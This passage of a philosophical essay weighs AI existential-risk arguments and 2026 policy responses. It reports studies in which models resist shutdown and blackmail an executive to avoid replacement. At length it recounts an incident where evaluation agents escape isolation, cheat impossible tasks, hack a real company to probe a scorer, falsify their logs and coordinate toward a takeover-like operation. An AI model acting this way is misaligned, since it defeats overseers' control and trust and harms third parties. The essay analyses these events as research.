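Even the second of those biases is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Someone who no longer wants to be a pianist isn't irrational to stop practising, and it is hard to say when giving up the ambition would have been a mistake about how to achieve it. A machine without this bias would have less reason to resist correction, but an engineer could not rely on the bias being absent, because a machine might protect its goals even if rationality doesn't require it to.

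### Whether the argument needs two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They say the first premise, that AI may reach a superintelligent level at which people lose control, requires general intelligence. The second premise, orthogonality, holds in their view only for instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given end, because a generally intelligent machine could also ask whether its goal was worth pursuing. The conclusion doesn't follow if the premises use different senses of "intelligence", and if they use the same sense, Müller and Cannon argue, at least one premise is false.

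The charge that the premises are incompatible works against anyone who imagines a machine that can outwit governments but can't question a goal such as making paperclips. It is less effective against Good's definition, which covers performance. An ultraintelligent machine would be better than any philosopher at discussing whether its goal was worthwhile, but it might still pursue that goal as before. Many people can argue very well against eating meat and still eat it. The premises are compatible if a machine can reflect on its goals without the reflection changing what it does, and nobody has shown that this is impossible.

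Müller and Cannon also accept that badly designed or badly used AI could do very significant damage without superintelligence. Such damage would fall short of domination, but it would not require Good's intelligence explosion.

### Tests in invented situations

Experimenters have long known that trained systems may pursue something other than what their designers intended. Thorstad describes an agent that had to minimise the number of visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks such examples prove little about modern language models, which understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and to say whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research.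 It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

A model's answer in conversation is weak evidence of what it would do during a task. *Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) gave 16 models from several companies control of email accounts at fictional firms. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced but did not eliminate it.

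Palisade Research, a non-profit, tested self-preservation more directly in 2025. It gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade explicitly instructed it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7. The drop suggests that o3 was often trying to finish the problems it had been given, although the remaining 7 runs are harder to explain that way.

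Both situations were contrived. Anthropic's researchers deliberately left the model few other ways to reach its goal, and an AI office assistant would seldom find proof of an executive's affair alongside a plan to replace the software. The 96% rate therefore doesn't predict how often such assistants will blackmail people. But the artificiality may also have lowered the rate. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. The studies show that some models will act against people's wishes under pressure, but not how often such pressure arises or whether a model would go on to seek lasting power.

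### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a test of AI agents' hacking ability led to an attack on a real company. OpenAI was testing its models with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back some data as proof. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to private databases.

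The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into through the specified weakness. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and within hours the group had worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

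Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
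| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't check these classifications in detail, but the classifications fit part of the theory of instrumental convergence. Many of the agents pursued access and credentials as a means to a passing score, although OpenAI had not asked them to.

Many agents took part in experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned that its own prospects were probably already near zero and that the sacrifice was rational. This behaviour is compatible with Omohundro's argument, which predicts a drive towards self-protection because survival is a means to a goal. An agent that has given up on its own task and cares about the group's success has little reason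 to survive. The incident therefore counts against the idea that such systems value survival for its own sake, and shows that a willingness to accept shutdown can accompany very harmful behaviour.

The agents' reasoning also weakens Thorstad's argument from moral understanding, which he published a month before the attack. Agents often recognised that what they were doing was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the investigators' scans, only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none of them tried.

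The conditions were unusual. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models were operating under reduced safeguards and that the main model was for internal research only. The investigators add that the agents may have learned to collaborate in training, which could partly explain why they obeyed one another. A hacking test with impossible tasks also encourages models to look for other things to hack. Still, the objection that the scenario was contrived is weaker here than for the blackmail study, because nobody designed this scenario to produce misconduct.

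### How far the July attack was from domination

Seven hundred agents broke into one company's systems for a test score. Domination would require a much broader aim, and there is no sign that these agents had one. Most of their concealment was also aimed at the scorer, and reasoning about how to deceive people was rare and weak. The agents put great effort into falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries, though those the investigators found were small experiments.

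The attack did not last long either. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time. The investigators think some outside process probably killed them. The next day Hugging Face cut off the rest. At least one remaining agent mistook the loss of access for an overloaded service and decided to wait. The agents had no plan for surviving the end of the test. However, the group's work could outlast any single agent. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget, and a later set of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July.

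People have a mixed record of noticing and stopping the behaviour. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the breach, and that OpenAI considered it as much a failure of alignment as of security. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal system. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations and replaced the system with a fresh copy, which erased the agents' messages. It let the experiments restart on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents were communicating again.

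This shows that people could interrupt the agents whenever they decided to, but that repairing a system does not change the goals of the agents using it. In July, weeks passed between the first warning and an effective response, and the damage was limited. Such a delay might matter much more with a machine far more capable than these agents.

Finding out what had happened was also difficult. The investigators had over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of the same model. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. This was a modest form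 of Good's circularity, because people were relying on a machine to judge the conduct of machines like it.

The August investigation also left open the most important questions, namely whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* includes both in its list of what METR thinks such an inquiry should establish. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July.

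Cotra, one of the investigators, draws a much more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity. She says that, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within six months agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Later, more capable models could then join it, weaken the company's security and gradually take over the development of their successors.

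Her percentage is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring the distance. She has good reason to be struck by how fast agents moved from editing a test file to organising hundreds of accomplices. But she writes that these agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky or to play a long game. A hidden operation would have to do both for months or years while people searched for it. A commenter on her post asked how a takeover would work and listed possibilities such as a robot coup or a biological weapon, most of which seemed unavailable in the next six months. Another pointed out that what she expects in that time is only the first step.

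### Power that people supply

Almost every later step in Cotra's account depends on people. They keep supplying computers, build more capable models, and hand over more of the company's work, while governments and armies come to rely on the results. This dependence is the best reason to doubt that intelligence brings power by itself. The smartest people in a country rarely run it. A general is powerful because soldiers obey him, and a banker because courts enforce her contracts. A machine smarter than both would still need people to follow its orders, or robots and factories of its own.

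Wood's comparison with other species doesn't remove this difficulty. Humans gained power over other animals through thousands of years of accumulated tools and cooperation, and a clever human alone in a forest has very little of that power. People also build machines, house them and pay for their electricity, whereas other animals had no such role in the rise of humans.

Yet the July agents developed some cooperation on their own, and within days they had divided up their work, appointed owners for shared tasks, set up mailboxes, and adopted a rule that one agent could veto another's plan. After some cases of mistaken identity, they began to sign their messages. These arrangements often failed. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, heard none, and went ahead. But the investigators believe the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar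 ability could not have achieved alone. Machines may therefore need less help from human institutions than a solitary genius would, at least for work they can do on computers.

For everything else, they would depend on what people had given them, as the machine does in Good's 1970 story about the off switch. The more work people have handed over, the harder it is to take that power back. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated the internal model that had carried out most of it, and lost the use of one research system. A government that tried to switch off the system running its payments and power stations would have to keep both going without it.

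## Evidence on whether the present generation must act

In 1965 Good thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The singularitarians Floridi describes think the present generation has a primary duty to prevent such a machine or make sure it is benign. Both expect a machine that far surpasses people and transforms the world. They disagree about whether humanity is in more danger with the machine or without it, so accepting the forecast is not enough to decide whether to build the machine quickly or hold back.

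In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He still argues for slower AI development, so that safety work can keep up.

Some simple arithmetic separates the facts at issue from the values. Suppose that slowing AI down for a year would cost ten million lives, because cures would arrive a year later, and that the extra year would reduce the probability of machines killing all eight billion people by $\Delta$. Counting only people alive today, the delay saves more lives on average than it costs if

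$$\Delta > \frac{10\text{ million}}{8\text{ billion}} = \frac{1}{800}.$$

The number of deaths and the reduction in extinction risk, $\Delta$, are both matters of fact, although nobody knows either. Whether a 1-in-800 reduction in that risk is worth ten million almost certain deaths is a moral question. Someone who also counts the people who might live in later centuries will accept a much smaller $\Delta$, while someone who gives priority to people who are ill now will want a larger one.

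A high risk of extinction does not guarantee a large $\Delta$. Someone who puts the risk at 90% has no reason to slow down if an extra year would not reduce it, whereas a 2% risk gives a strong reason to slow down if the year would halve it.

### The case for acting early

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that some problems must be dealt with before the first superintelligent machine arrives. For example, a small group might use less advanced AI to take over a country, and the superintelligent machine would then work for that group. On this view, it is not enough to make sure that the machine has the aims its makers intended and then let it solve everything else. Good's proviso about docility was a version of that plan.

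Institutions also need time. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Negotiating a treaty or replacing a leader can take years, and intelligent machines might not shorten that much, so people would have to start on these changes before the intelligence explosion begins.

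Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a country would rather have a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources than a 20% chance of all of it. The United States and China could therefore both gain from promising now to share, whereas a country that had already won would have no reason to promise anything. But the winner would also have no reason to keep an earlier promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible is very challenging. The two countries would also have to agree roughly on the odds. If each thinks it will probably win, both may prefer the race to an equal split.

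Their most general argument is that much of the preparation costs little if the explosion never comes. Like home insurance, it has to be arranged before the danger arrives. Floridi objects that this kind of reasoning would also justify carrying a wooden stake in case of vampires. A stake is cheaper than insurance, but people insure their houses because houses do burn down. Low cost therefore helps the case only if there is also some evidence of danger. The argument applies much more to training officials and drafting laws than to holding back a technology that might cure diseases.

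Early action could include speeding up AI progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest starting an intelligence explosion sooner as one way to slow it down. If people improve AI software faster now, less room for improvement will remain when machines take over the research, and the fastest period will be less extreme. This works only if people can use up much of that room first. If software can still improve by many orders of magnitude, as Davidson and Houlden assumed, an extra tenfold improvement would bring the explosion closer without making it much gentler.

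### The case for waiting

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that early work on some problems may turn out to be useless. For example, if AI will soon transform the search for new drugs, expanding the manual search today has limited value. They also expect nanotechnology to arrive late in the explosion and would leave it to a few specialists for now.

Amodei makes a stronger argument for waiting, although he now wants to slow down. He thinks a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Trying to solve their alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from present models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

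This is a good reason to have postponed some of the research, but a weaker reason to have postponed everything. The measures Amodei now recommends include trained outside evaluators, common safety standards and agreements with rival countries. Work on these could have started in 2023 without a dangerous model, and the extra three years would have been useful.

Whether to work now or later depends partly on how fast knowledge improves. Suppose research on controlling AI becomes 50% more productive each year because there are better systems to study. A year of work three years from now would then achieve $1.5^3 \approx 3.4$ times as much as a year of work today. Waiting is better if the chance that the later work will still be in time is above $1/3.4$, or about 30%. Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 should put that chance much lower than someone who expects one in 2050.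 The ninth condition, that acting now beats waiting, therefore depends heavily on the fourth, that the machines will arrive in the foreseeable future.

The calculation treats the two kinds of work as alternatives, but early work can make later work more productive, for example by training the people who will do it. Another option is to decide now and act later. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on an event that would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the labour of machine-learning researchers. Governments could then prepare expensive measures and use them only if that event occurred. But companies would have to measure AI's share of the labour, and they could argue for months about what counts as half.

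### Whether the warnings distract people

Floridi considers the concern "irresponsibly distracting" and a preoccupation of rich societies. He cites a 2019 report by two United Nations agencies, which found that 2.2 billion people lacked safely managed drinking water and 4.2 billion lacked safely managed sanitation, and he thinks it immoral to speculate about Hollywood scenarios in such a world. Others argue more narrowly that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. The journal *Nature* gave this reason in an editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how the public discusses risk, criticises the editorial.

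An experiment can test the narrower charge. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online surveys between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. One group saw five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group saw five about its immediate harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

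If the warnings were distracting, participants who read about extinction should have rated the immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table gives the differences.

| How participants rated immediate harms | Survey | Scale | Difference from control group | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
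| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven differences is in the direction the critics would expect, and it falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. It also did not recur in the third survey, which had 4,800 participants. That survey's figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small distraction effect but not with one as large as 0.42. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

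These results count against the idea that warnings about extinction make people care less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. But participants rated each risk separately, so they could rate all of them highly. A legislature that spends a day on superintelligence cannot spend that day on deepfakes, and a foundation faces the same limit with its money. Hoes and Gilardi measured attitudes immediately after people read a few headlines, so their study doesn't show how years of such coverage affect budgets. They also asked for rankings and offered participants a petition to sign, which are closer to real choices, but they based their conclusion about distraction on the ratings.

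The main analysis also does not address Floridi's broader charge. He was worried about water, sanitation and climate change, but the immediate harms in these surveys all come from AI. Someone could remain just as concerned about biased software and still give less to a charity that digs wells.

Existential warnings may not be powerful enough to distract many people from other causes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns based on them have not produced sustained mobilization, and that public concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, the warnings also do little to bring about the action they are meant to prompt, and campaigners for strict AI rules might do better to talk about jobs.

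### The calls to slow down in 2026

During 2026 many people who build AI said that its development might have to slow down. In June Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause development, loosely modelled on the treaties that limited intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading companies would have to take part and prove that they had slowed down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think this was a genuine call to slow down.

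In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development, which the world "lacks", as quoted in Fortune (2026). They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Asking for the tools to be developed before anyone has to use them is a modest request, but it is also an admission by well-informed people that nobody could deliberately slow the whole field in July 2026.

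Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the difficulty of slowing down to competition, since a company that slows down alone would fall behind. Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what a company gains by racing while the others hold back. Suppose there are two companies, and each scores 3 if both slow down, 1 if both race, and 0 if it slows down alone. If racing alone scores 4, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, and an agreement will fail unless somebody punishes cheating. If racing alone scores only 2, because the company might lose control of what it builds, each will slow down as long as it is sure the other will too, so inspections might be enough to sustain an agreement.

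Amodei's proposal in September fits the second version. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents behaving like those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies and governments in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that these governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

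Sam Altman said he agreed that frontier AI development needs to be paced and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the idea too, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could choose not to release new capabilities. Withholding a model from the public would reduce misuse, but it would not stop an intelligence explosion, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

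President Trump refused to slow down. Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called the proposal to slow down an attempt to curb China's AI development. Both Trump and the newspaper treat AI as a contest with one winner, in which restraint only helps the other side.

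Two weeks later Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. It has four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it is not a law and establishes no common auditor or testing method. None of the layers limits how fast a company may advance, so although the accord might make companies more careful, it leaves the problem of competition unchanged.

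The American government had already shown that it could hold companies back. Fortune reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to it after officials found that it had similar capabilities. These measures affected the use of finished models, not research, but they came from a government that opposed a general slowdown. Trump's refusal therefore shows that a slowdown is politically difficult, not that a government lacks the power to impose one.

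### What Anthropic did in November

Amodei went further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI improves itself and regulate the pace of the most advanced systems. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that regulators could block a model's training as well as its release. The law would apply only to frontier companies, which makes it harder to see as an attempt to hurt small competitors.

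Under the proposed speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for work on safety. Anthropic adopted its own, shorter wait. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the wait is 14 days and that Anthropic's share price rose about 8% on the news. Investors evidently did not expect the new measures to cost the company much.

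Suppose a rule required companies to wait before using a new model in their research. If the model would make research 10% faster, a company would lose 1.4 days of progress by waiting 14 days and nine by waiting 90. If the model would double the pace, a 90-day wait would lose 90 days of progress. The rule therefore delays research more when the feedback loop is stronger, which is sensible for a precaution against an intelligence explosion. A 90-day wait also limits the process to about four rounds a year, whereas a 14-day wait allows 26. Companies might try to evade the rule by dividing one large improvement into several that are too small to trigger it.

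Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and that it found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei said the delay was not a response to any particular incident. He described the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them if competitors caught up.

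Delaying one model may also slow research less than it appears to, because researchers who cannot train one system will work on another. OpenAI's researchers did this when the company restricted experiments on Astra in August. If the new work is on safety, as Anthropic intends, that is an advantage, but safety techniques often make models more useful as well.

The evaluators have also had less access than the original promise implied. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have worked with Anthropic's new models since mid-October. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes this but says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets. Rivals have no reason to believe that a company has slowed down if its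 evaluators cannot verify it.

This is encouraging but limited evidence for the eighth condition, that action now changes the outcome. Within six months of the letter, two rival companies had accepted outside evaluators and one had postponed a major training run. Governments had also made a little progress. Amodei mentions a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. But none of this produced a binding limit on the pace of research, and nobody has shown that the steps made a dangerous outcome less likely. Punto Informatico says a law may have a better chance in the new Congress, where the Democrats have a majority, though Trump could veto it.

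### Prevention or care

Floridi's third dogma allows two kinds of duty, to prevent the singularity or to make sure it is benign, and political positions in 2026 divided the same way. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei wants to build it carefully. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

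Amodei's first reason applies only to a pause that leaves some countries out. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If he would, he and Casar disagree mostly about what is possible; otherwise, they disagree about how much the benefits are worth and how safely anyone can build such a machine. Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks his company can build one safely, or how it would find out if it couldn't. This matters because the company earns its money by continuing, and its promise to stop depends entirely on its own judgement.

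### Whose duty it is

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom but doubts that the industry should police itself. He observes that Anthropic is winning the race, and he thinks regulation can change what the market rewards. Amodei's conflict of interest is real, because a general slowdown would help the leading company keep its lead and he has an obvious reason to prefer rules that let Anthropic go on building. But Karpf objects to Amodei as a regulator, which does not show that Anthropic has no duty to be careful. Amodei himself says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

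The phrase "the present generation" assigns the duty to too many people. Most of the world's eight billion people can do little about AI except vote, and many cannot vote. MacAskill and Moorhouse think machine-learning researchers have unusual influence because companies compete to hire them. Researchers could refuse as a group to work for a company that crossed certain lines, but they would lose most of that power once AI could do their jobs. The signers of the July letter used a little of this power by making a request, but they did not threaten to leave.

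Whether the duty is "primary" depends on what other duties it must outweigh. Controlling AI mostly requires specialists, inspections and laws, while sanitation mostly requires money and construction, so a country can usually pursue both. A person can therefore take the risk seriously without ranking it above poverty. The evidence supports this position, because AI systems have already attacked a real company against their owners' wishes, they are speeding up the research that produces their successors, and some precautions are cheap.

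A believer would need to show that action can substantially reduce the risk before ranking the duty among the few that come before nearly everything else. Nobody has shown this for the world as a whole. Amodei's informed opinion is that a year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but he gives no figure. Someone who counts trillions of possible future people might accept even a tiny reduction as enough, but that conclusion depends on a disputed moral premise. The same premise could put pandemics or nuclear war first if money spent on preventing them reduced extinction risk more.

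It is easier to argue that the people who build the machines must act. A civil engineer's first professional duty is to keep her bridge from falling down, even though malaria kills far more people than collapsing bridges do. A company that uses one AI system to build a more powerful one has the same kind of duty, and it can accept that duty without settling whether AI is the world's greatest problem.
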